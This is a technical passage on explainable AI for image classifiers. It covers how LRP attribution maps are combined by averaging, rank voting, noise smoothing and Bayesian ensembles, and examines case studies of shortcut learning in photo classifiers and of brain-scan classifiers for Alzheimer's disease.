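| Way of combining | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3 | −2 | 2 | Pixel 1 |
| Mean after scaling to equal maxima | 0.75 | −0.4 | 0.7 | Pixel 1, narrowly |
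| Mean after scaling to equal Euclidean norms | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 | Tie of pixels 1 and 3 |
| Mean after scaling to equal sums of absolute scores | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.42 | Pixel 3 |
| Average rank (1 is highest) | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Tie of pixels 1 and 3 |
| Lower of the two scores | 1 | −4 | 2 | Pixel 3 |
| Variance of the two scores | 4 | 4 | 0 | Tie of pixels 1 and 2 |

An advantage of the plain mean for LRP is that if every map sums to the logit, so does their mean. Here the mean sums to 3, like both original maps. But maps with large scores dominate the mean, as the LRP-0 map does here. Scaling the maps reduces this dominance, but there are several reasonable ways to scale, and they don't all rank the same pixel first. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) compares several normalization techniques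 as well as several ways of combining maps.

When maps disagree about a pixel, the method of combining them can raise or lower that pixel's score. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) combines maps for different parts of a network's internal representation by taking their variance at each pixel. The result is sparser than the mean of the absolute scores, and sometimes too sparse. In the three-pixel example, the variance is zero at pixel 3, the only pixel on which the two rules agree.

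By contrast, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes a variant that divides each segment's mean relevance by the variance across methods plus a constant, so segments where the methods disagree get less relevance. With a constant of 1, the plain mean map (3, −2, 2) becomes (0.6, −0.4, 2), and pixel 3 has by far the highest relevance. A reader who sees a sparse ensemble map with a single bright patch therefore needs to know how the analyst combined the maps before concluding that the model has a narrow focus.

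The result also depends on whether the analyst thresholds the maps before or after combining them. If the analyst first thresholds each map at half its maximum, LRP-0 keeps pixel 1 and the positive-only rule keeps pixels 1 and 3, so only pixel 1 is in both masks. If the analyst averages the maps before thresholding the mean at half its maximum, pixels 1 and 3 both remain.

Averaging nearly identical methods gives their shared result extra weight, as duplicate configurations do in a grid. For example, averaging the maps from LRP-0, gradient times input, the epsilon rule with a tiny epsilon, and the positive-only rule gives (4, −3, 2). The first three maps are nearly identical, so this average combines only two different maps and is closer to LRP-0 than the plain mean of those two.

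### What averaging removes

Suppose that $K$ maps each give a pixel a score with variance $s^2$, and that the scores of any two maps have correlation $r$. The variance of their mean is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, divided by $K^2$:

$$\frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2}{K^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

If the maps are uncorrelated, averaging ten of them cuts the variance to a tenth of a single map's. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, the same reduction as averaging about 1.8 uncorrelated maps. Adding more maps cannot reduce it below 50%.

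Averaging also leaves any error that the maps share. Write the score from map $k$ as $t + b + e_k$, where $t$ is the correct score, $b$ is an error common to all the maps, and $e_k$ is an error specific to map $k$ that is zero on average. The mean of the maps is then

$$t + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k.$$

The last term shrinks as $K$ grows, but $b$ stays the same. Suppose a patch should hold 20% of the relevance, and every method assigns it 30 percentage points too much because the patch has sharp edges. The average of a thousand maps will be close to 50%. The spread between the maps cannot reveal this error, because $b$ cancels when one map is subtracted from another.

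*Aggregating explanation methods* gives a more optimistic argument. It imagines a true explanation $\hat{E}$ and measures the error of each map $E_k$ by its squared distance from $\hat{E}$. The error of the mean map $\bar{E}$ is then

$$\lVert \bar{E} - \hat{E} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert E_k - \hat{E} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert E_k - \bar{E} \rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average error of the methods, and the second is their variance around the mean map. Unless all the maps are identical, the mean map has a smaller error than the average method.

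The three-pixel maps illustrate this guarantee. Suppose the true explanation is the effect of removing each pixel, (1, −4, 2). LRP-0 is off by 4 at pixel 1 and the positive-only rule is off by 4 at pixel 2, so each has a squared error of 16. Their mean, (3, −2, 2), has a squared error of 8, half that of either map.

Suppose instead that the true explanation is gradient times input, (5, −4, 2). LRP-0 then has no error, the positive-only rule has an error of 32, and the mean of the two maps again has an error of 8. The formula guarantees that the mean's error is no higher than the average error of the two methods, which is 16, but it doesn't guarantee that the mean does as well as the better method, here LRP-0.

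The argument for averaging maps also assumes that there is a single true explanation. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) states this assumption and repeats the derivation in more detail. LRP-0 and the positive-only rule are used to answer different questions, and their average may not be a better answer to either.

### Voting on patches

Ranking the patches in each map and combining the rankings avoids putting the scores on a common scale. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* with ten attribution methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and occlusion. They divided each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, scored each patch by its mean absolute attribution and selected the top 20. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 256 such patches, so the top 20 cover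 about 8% of its area.

They compared simple averaging with four ways of voting:

- Borda count gives each patch points according to its position in each ranking and adds them up.
- Reciprocal rank fusion adds up $1/(c + \text{rank})$, where $c$ is a constant, so high positions count for more.
- Kemeny–Young finds the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of patches compared with the original rankings.
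- The Schulze method also compares patches in pairs, and follows chains of majorities when there is no clear winner.

Rank aggregation methods can produce different winners from the same rankings. Suppose three maps rank three patches in the order A, B, C, and two maps rank them B, C, A. A Borda count that gives two points for each first place and one for each second puts B ahead of A by 7 points to 6. Kemeny–Young and Schulze put A first, because three of the five maps rank it above each of the other patches. Reciprocal rank fusion puts B first with the common setting $c = 60$ and A first with $c = 0$.

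The theory behind voting assumes that each ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\left(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ controls the amount of noise and is unrelated to the gamma rule. Xu and colleagues ran each vote twice, once unfiltered with all ten methods and once filtered to only the top few. For the filtered vote, they used a statistical test to check that the top methods' distances from the combined ranking followed the exponential pattern.

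To score a selection of patches, they replaced the pixels in those patches with the dataset's mean value. The fidelity score measures the effect on the network's accuracy, and the consistency score measures the effect on its predictions. The paper defines both scores as the amount of change but treats lower values as better, so the figures are presumably the accuracy that remains and the share of predictions that stay the same. The table gives both scores for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin lesions. For the four voting methods, it lists the unfiltered result first, then the filtered one.

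| Method | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple averaging | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Schulze | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
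| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on all four scores. Filtered voting did better than the best single method on both DermaMNIST scores and on ImageNet fidelity, but no ensemble beat it on ImageNet consistency. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that theory-guided voting brings a clear improvement is therefore too strong for ImageNet.

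The experiment also does not show why filtering helps. Filtering removes some methods from the vote, so part of the gain may come just from leaving out the weak ones. A simple average of the same filtered methods would help settle this, but the results table does not include one.

The filter also cannot detect an error that all the methods share. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so Xu and colleagues measure distances from the combined ranking instead. Ten maps that all follow the outlines of objects would be close to their combined ranking even if the network did not use outlines. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a correct ranking may not exist.

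Xu and colleagues also tested whether the rankings need to be independent. They trained separate models on disjoint parts of the data and found no meaningful difference from training them all on the same data. This test addresses dependence from shared training data, but it does not rule out problems from combining closely related methods. The ten methods include both DeepLIFT and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT.

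Averaging attribution maps also did not reliably make the result more stable when noise was added to the images. On ImageNet, Gaussian noise changed the consistency score slightly more for simple averaging than for the best single method (0.174 against 0.160). Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, changed the score less for simple averaging (0.028 against 0.068).

The ten methods did not include LRP, so we don't know whether voting over its propagation rules would do better. Scoring LRP maps by mean absolute attribution would also count evidence against the class as importance.

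### Averaging over altered inputs

Independent random changes to the input come closest to the ideal case in the variance formula, because the errors they cause are uncorrelated for a given image. SmoothGrad averages gradients over such changes. *SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) does the same for LRP, averaging the maps of 50 copies of an image, each with a little Gaussian noise added.

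In the three-pixel network, the LRP-0 score of pixel 1 jumps from 5 to 0 when the hidden neuron switches off. Averaging over noisy copies of the image smooths out this jump. If noise switches the neuron off in half of the copies, the average score is about 2.5. This is a fair summary of the scores near this image, although no single copy has a score of 2.5.

On VGG-16, Raulf and colleagues saw minor improvements from smoothing for every rule they tried, mainly less background noise. In some photographs, though, smoothing a composite's map moved its whole focus. When they asked six people which maps explained the label better, people tended to prefer the unsmoothed maps if those showed more edges and detail. The survey is very small and measures plausibility. *SAM* found that smoothing also risks making the maps of different models look alike.

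The spread between the 50 maps can help detect adversarial examples, because relevance varied more for them than for ordinary images. Raulf and colleagues detected 138 of 253 adversarial examples by setting a threshold on this variation. They then painted the pixels with the most variable relevance white, 1,000 at a time, until the prediction changed. This restored the correct label in 44 cases.

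How many copies are enough? In their 2025 analysis of LRP, Binder and colleagues answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent values within a known range. If a pixel's score always lies between $z_l$ and $z_u$, the average over $m$ copies differs from its expected value by at least $t$ with probability

$$P \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2 t^2 m}{(z_u - z_l)^2}\right).$$

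To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to use

$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies. Binder and colleagues prove that the range is 1 for the positive-only rule when the relevance at the output is set to 1, however large the network's weights are. With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives $\ln(40)/0.02 \approx 184.4$, so 185 copies are enough.

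This guarantee is almost useless for single pixels. A map of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 scores that sum to 1, so the mean score is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 is 5,000 times as large. Reducing the guaranteed error to that mean would take about 4.6 billion copies. Far fewer are probably enough in practice, because the bound also covers the extreme case of a pixel whose score jumps between 0 and 1.

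The bound is more useful for patches. Under the positive-only rule, the share of relevance in a patch also lies between 0 and 1, so the same 185 copies are enough to estimate that share to within 0.1. An analyst could distinguish a patch with 60% of the relevance from one with 30%. The analyst has to draw the patch before computing these maps, because the bound does not cover a patch chosen for its high scores in the same maps.

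The other rules have much weaker guarantees. With $\beta > 0$, the range for a network with $n$ layers is

$$z_u - z_l = 2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ and only two layers, the range is 12, which raises the number of copies needed from 185 to about 26,600. The range for gradients depends on the size of the weights in every layer. For all of these methods, the error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

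Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged the maps of two separate sets of altered copies and calculated the distance between the two averages. The copies differed either in noise or in brightness and colour. These changes leave every object in place, so the maps did not have to be aligned before averaging, as they would with shifted or rotated copies.

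On ResNet-50, with Gaussian noise and 25 copies in each set, the median distance between average maps was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for the positive-only rule. Most of this gap comes from scale. If one method gives the averages (100, 50) and (110, 40) and another gives (1, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.4), the first distance is 100 times the second, although the two methods' maps differ only in scale. After Binder and colleagues scaled every average map to the same Euclidean norm, the ratio fell to 2.2.

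Binder and colleagues revised these ratios to 433.5 and 1.1 in the supplement to the 2026 conference version. The table gives the supplement's results for the same network, noise and number of copies. A ratio above 1 means that the two averages were closer together with LRP.

| LRP rule | Squared gradient, raw | Squared gradient, normalized | Gradient times input, raw | Gradient times input, normalized |
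|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 433.5 | 1.1 | 530.0 | 5.5 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 68.1 | 0.5 | 83.2 | 2.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 405.2 | 1.1 | 495.4 | 5.3 |
| Gamma, γ = 100 | 334.1 | 0.9 | 408.5 | 4.5 |

The normalized columns matter more to someone who rescales each map before applying a threshold. In those columns, the positive-only rule does only slightly better than squared gradients on this network, and alpha 2, beta 1 does worse than squared gradients. All four settings still converge clearly better than gradient times input.

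On EfficientNetV2-S, the gamma rule with γ = 1,000 did much worse than squared gradients after normalization, with a ratio of 0.2. The published version therefore includes a "lifted" rule that raises gamma at any neuron where the denominator would be too close to zero. For the neuron with contributions of +4 and −5, it would raise a gamma of 1 to about 1.56. The lifted rule increased the ratio to 1.6.

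Fast convergence shows only that more copies would hardly change the average. As with max-sensitivity, a method that returns the same map for every image would get the best possible result, and the positive-only rule has some of this advantage.

### Averaging over trained networks

Two networks can be equally accurate and rely on different evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared feature rankings from models trained on tabular data. The mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two models built from decision trees, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. An ensemble of only one type of model may therefore understate how much the explanation depends on the choice of model.

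The most stable attribution method can also depend on the network. *Position* (2026) argues that stability is a property of the model and the method together. It cites a medical-imaging study in which XRAI produced the most repeatable maps on the InceptionV3 network but performed differently on DenseNet-121. A method that is stable on one network therefore needs to be tested again on another.

Bayesian neural networks provide a systematic way to vary the weights. Training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, and the prediction is an average over networks drawn from that distribution. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) also averages the LRP maps of these networks, using up to 100 draws. It then measures how many of the top-scoring pixels remain top-scoring after small adversarial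 changes to the image.

For ordinary networks, the top pixels often changed even when the prediction did not. With the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, the Bayesian averages were considerably more stable on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small greyscale images. The gain was modest on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

Carbone and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem. Training determines how a network responds to changes that turn one realistic image into another, but hardly constrains its response to unrealistic changes. Those unconstrained responses differ from network to network and average out to zero. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and unlimited training data, and they suspect that CIFAR-10 has too few images for its complexity to come close to these conditions. They consider the approach unsuitable for large-scale applications yet, because accurate Bayesian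 networks are very hard to train on complex data.

Raulf and colleagues found that SmoothLRP performed about as well as a Bayesian version of LRP, and inferred that accounting for uncertainty about the weights adds little to an explanation. They compared the methods only visually and on a small number of images, which is not enough to establish this. The two averages also describe different things, since SmoothLRP keeps the network fixed while Bayesian LRP varies the weights.

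Averaging attribution maps over several networks makes sense if people use the average of the networks' predictions. It can mislead if they use only one of the networks. Suppose two networks classify the photograph with two boats, and one relies entirely on the left boat and the other on the right. The average map marks both boats equally, although neither network uses both. A developer who wants to know why one of these networks made a mistake needs that network's own map.

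## Conclusions put to the test: image shortcuts and brain scans

Researchers have used LRP maps to argue that a photo classifier relied on shortcuts, and that a network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from the correct parts of the brain. The first argument is much stronger, mainly because the researchers also edited the photographs and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

### A tag on horse pictures

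*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarizes an image by the statistics of its local features. Both recognised horses well in Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. But for certain horse pictures, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of horse pictures.

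The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector prediction from "car" to "horse".

These edits support the claim more strongly than the patch does because they test it directly and their outcome does not depend on a propagation rule, a threshold or a way of pooling colours. The cut shows that the classifier depends on the tag in pictures of horses, and the Ferrari shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" without a horse. The cut alone would be weaker evidence, since a hole in an image can disturb a classifier for other reasons. The neural network is a partial control because the same cut left its decision almost unchanged. A better control would be to cut out or paste in an area of the same size without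 a tag.

The map still gave the researchers something to test. To avoid reading thousands of maps by eye, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP map for each image of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which estimates the number of distinct groups from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A person then inspects the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a tag in wide pictures. Two of these reflect the same cue, presumably because the tag lies in a different place in each format, so the number of clusters need not match the number of strategies.

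SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to classify horses soundly. The network needs square images, so the software pads the borders, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from this padding, which was mostly plain blue in their images. Inspecting the maps of all 20 classes by hand had not revealed this. An intervention also supports this finding, since changing the padding strongly affected the output.

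### When almost every image has the shortcut

Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the clustering had plenty of examples with and without it. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested a harder situation, with little data and a shortcut that almost perfectly predicts the label. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the shortcut spread symmetrically over the classes and one with it spread asymmetrically. They then tried to repair the resulting classifiers with five methods:

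- Group DRO concentrates on the group of images with the worst results.
- DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that represents the shortcut, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the network during training for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD generates minimally changed images that flip the prediction, and adds them to the training data.

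All the methods except CFKD need labels for which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore ran those four methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

The three methods that use explanations (the last three in the list) generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. If 198 of 200 training images in a class have a watermark, for example, the clustering has to identify the other two as a group rather than as separate outliers. Having so few unmarked images also makes it hard to choose settings. If the validation set contains two, accuracy on them can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a single image can determine which setting looks best.

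The good results of explanation-based repair provide little evidence about relevance maps, because CFKD works with edited images and the two ClArC methods work with directions in the internal activations. Relevance maps were used mainly in SpRAy, the step that caused trouble.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise the tag as irrelevant as soon as they saw it highlighted. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether maps help people who do not know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if no shortcut switched 10% or more.

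They compared maps by SSIM, the structural similarity index. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
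| Both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first two rows are uncomfortably close because the maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but also to a considerable degree when it does not. Adding the tag separates the same two models more clearly. It switches more than 85% of predictions in the model that uses the tag and less than 10% in the one that does not.

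The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no warning. That fits Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are nearly the same for both models. The other three values count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so those maps differed. But the user would have no normal model to compare with, and two normal models might differ just as much.

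Their experiment with 200 people is more informative. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about shortcuts, the shortcut model's median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. Only a method that tests for concepts named in advance lowered the median rating to 2, and only among people who had been warned.

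*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing explanations across all types. A score can show that explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, but someone still has to notice the difference and understand it. The aeroplane padding is a better counterexample, because nobody suspected it and SpRAy found it. However, SpRAy analysed the maps of a whole class, and many of those images contained the shortcut. Neither the experiment with people nor the table above used LRP.

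### Which brain region comes first

In medicine, researchers more often use maps to reassure themselves that a network relies on the right thing. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a convolutional network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 969 brain scans of 344 people. It classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. They computed LRP maps of the Alzheimer's score for everyone, including the healthy, mainly with the positive-only rule (a beta of 0). An atlas divided each map into regions, and they ranked the regions in three ways:

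- the sum of relevance in the region,
- its density, which is the sum divided by the number of voxels,
- its gain, which is the sum divided by the average sum for healthy people.

The choice can decide which region comes first, as three invented regions show:

| Region | Voxels | Sum, patients | Density | Sum, healthy people | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 2 |
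| Medium | 4,000 | 400 | 0.10 | 100 | 4 |
| Small | 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 1 | 20 |

Each region ranks first on one measure. The small region's first place on gain is fragile because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If its sum in healthy people were 6 instead of 1, its gain would fall to 3.3, below the medium region's.

In the real maps, the sum largely followed the size of the region. Areas of the temporal lobe ranked highest by gain, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, both of which Alzheimer's disease is known to affect. Böhle and colleagues then repeated the rankings with betas from 0 to 1 and compared the top ten regions. The ranking by sum changed least, the one by density changed somewhat more, and the one by gain was unstable for high and widely separated betas. The sum's stability is a weak reason to prefer it, since part of that stability must come from the size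 of the regions, which is the same for every beta.

To check the maps against anatomy, they correlated relevance in the hippocampus with its volume in correctly classified patients. With a beta of 0, the correlation was −0.56, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. With a beta of 1, it weakened to −0.36, and the shared variance fell from 31% to 13%. With Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was only 0.10 and not significant.

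Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that low betas are closer to the biology, but it is only a sign of plausibility. The hippocampus shrinks along with much of the rest of the brain, so its relevance could correlate with its volume even if the network mainly used other tissue. In the validation by Dyrba and colleagues, who built the viewer with the sliders, relevance in the whole brain also correlated with hippocampal volume.

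Böhle and colleagues warn that heatmaps are "quite sensitive to the specific algorithms" and their parameters and depend strongly on the classifier, though they found their own maps relatively robust to beta. Later work has used beta values far outside the range they tested. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, for example, sets beta to 4 because this worked well in practice. With this setting, a neuron with both positive and negative inputs passes five times its relevance to the positive inputs and minus four times its relevance to the negative inputs.

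According to the review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, three studies of this kind consistently found the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe important. This agreement is less reassuring because the two Alzheimer's studies in the review's table of backpropagation methods both used 344 people from the same public database.

### Networks that have to use one region

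Siegel and colleagues had a better way to check maps of brain scans, because they knew where the signal was. They took a measurement such as the volume of the hippocampus, removed the variation it shares with other brain measurements, and trained networks to predict what was left. When they retrained the networks with the structure and its surroundings blanked out, the networks could predict almost nothing.

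They counted a false positive when relevance more than 2 cm from the structure exceeded the 99th percentile of relevance within 2 cm of it. The table lists the false positive rates for four LRP composites and SmoothGrad in four of the eight tasks. All four composites use the epsilon rule in the last layer.

| Rule in the convolutional layers | Hippocampus volume | Caudate volume | Insular gyrus thickness | Gyrus rectus area |
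|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1, with flat in the first layer | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Positive-only | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Positive-only, with flat in the first layer | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Using the flat rule in the first layer lowered the rate in all eight tasks for both types of composite. Some of this reduction may come from smoothing, which lowers isolated peaks. LRP still did far worse than SmoothGrad in every task. On ImageNet photographs, LRP did well and SmoothGrad less well, so a rule's success on photographs is a poor reason to trust it on brain scans.

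Siegel and colleagues suggest that these composites draw relevance to sharp edges such as those of the ventricles, discard evidence that lowers the prediction, and amplify unusually bright or dark voxels. They have not tested these explanations separately. They do not attribute the problem to LRP in general, because gradient times input (LRP-0) performed well.

This also helps explain the multiple sclerosis results, where LRP and SmoothGrad gave conflicting results on whether an age-prediction network relied more on the ventricles in patients. Gradient times input matched SmoothGrad, while Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to using the positive-only rule in every layer, matched the LRP composites. The conclusion therefore reverses between propagation rules, even within LRP.

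*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the rules and parameters and comparing LRP with other methods, including Grad-CAM and deletion tests. The choice of comparison matters because Grad-CAM, which agreed with the LRP composites on the ventricles, did badly when the location of the signal was known. The paper also suggests checking the overlap with regions that experts marked, which again measures plausibility.

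### The outline of the brain

An Alzheimer's classifier can also rely on features outside the brain. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, found that such features were crucial to one network's decisions. The usual remedy is skull-stripping, which removes everything except the brain from the image, but this creates an artificial edge between the brain and a black background.

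In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks exploit that edge. They used 1,980 scans, half from patients, with and without the skull. They also turned the scans into pure black and white at three brightness cut-offs, which removes texture but keeps shape. Networks trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans averaged 81.6% accuracy, and those trained on black-and-white versions reached 78.1% to 81.6%. With the skull left in, accuracy on ordinary scans was only 71.1%.

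In the LRP maps, made with the positive-only rule, most of the relevance was at the edge of the tissue. The similarity between different networks' maps depended heavily on how it was measured. The table compares each network's maps with those of the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans. Overlap is the intersection over union of masks that keep the top 40% or 10% of relevance.

| Training scans | SSIM | Overlap, top 40% | Overlap, top 10% |
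|---|---|---|---|
| Skull-stripped, black and white, lowest cut-off | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle cut-off | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| With skull, black and white, lowest cut-off | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| With skull, ordinary | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The third network's maps are very similar by SSIM, but their brightest areas hardly overlap with the reference. An analyst who reported only SSIM would reach the wrong conclusion about the patches.

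Shape is evidently enough for a network to reach roughly this accuracy. But the black-and-white scans were used to train new networks, so this does not prove that the network trained on ordinary scans ignores texture. Showing altered scans to the original network would test that. Accuracy on scans with the skull also rose, from 71.1% to 78.0%, when Tinauer and colleagues turned them black and white at the highest cut-off, so the artificial edge is not the only useful source of contrast.

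It is also debatable whether the outline is a shortcut, because the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and this changes its outline. Unlike a source tag, which has nothing to do with horses, the outline can carry information about the disease. A neurologist would have to judge whether the network is detecting real tissue loss or an error made by the skull-stripping software.

### What an empty region shows

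The tag case supports two of the four common conclusions from a map, that the model uses a region and that it relies on a shortcut, because edited images and common sense supplied what the map could not show. Claims that one model focuses more narrowly than another have weaker support. Böhle and colleagues' maps became sparser as they raised beta, although the network stayed the same. A group using a beta of 1 could therefore report a narrower focus than a group using 0, even if their models were identical.

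The hardest conclusion to support is that a model does not use a region. In one test, a network had to use the hippocampus to predict corrected hippocampal volume, but Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer ranked the hippocampus among the top three brain regions in only 6% of cases. Someone reading those maps would usually have wrongly concluded that the hippocampus was unimportant to the network.

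LRP can miss a region too. Böhle and colleagues explain that a beta above 0 can lower the relevance of small diseased areas next to healthy-looking tissue. Suppose a network's Alzheimer's score is $A - B = 3 - 1 = 2$, where neuron $A$ responds to signs of disease and neuron $B$ to healthy tissue. A small spot supplies half of the input to $A$ and all of the input to $B$, and all inputs are positive. With a beta of 1 (and therefore an alpha of 2), $A$ receives a relevance of 4 and $B$ receives −2. The spot's relevance is then

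$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 + 2 \times 1 \times (-2) = 0.$$

Yet removing the spot lowers the score from 2 to 1.5. No threshold above zero would include the spot in the mask, so a threshold sweep would not reveal the problem. The positive-only rule would give the spot a relevance of 1, and LRP-0 would give it 0.5.

A network's behaviour can make it more credible that the network does not use part of an image. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that plays the video game Pinball and found that its maps did not highlight the flippers. The network did score by nudging the table rather than using the flippers. But it might still use their pixels, for instance to judge where the ball is. One could test this by erasing the flippers from the screen and checking whether the network chooses the same moves.

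The same gap affects the argument for SmoothGrad on brain scans. Siegel and colleagues treat any relevance outside the target structure as an error, because networks learned nothing once the structure was missing. This shows that the structure is necessary, but not that the network ignores everything else. Suppose the measured volume $h$ of the hippocampus is the sum of a local part $t$, which the network has to predict, and an unrelated part $g$ that depends on overall brain size:

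$$h = t + g.$$

Overall size alone carries no information about $t$, so the network cannot predict $t$ without the hippocampus. But a network given both can calculate $t = h - g$, which uses tissue far from the hippocampus. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their supplement, and argue that explanations in medicine should favour regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable for a doctor, but it means that SmoothGrad's clean background may leave out tissue the network uses. Altering that tissue while leaving the hippocampus visible to the same trained network would test this.
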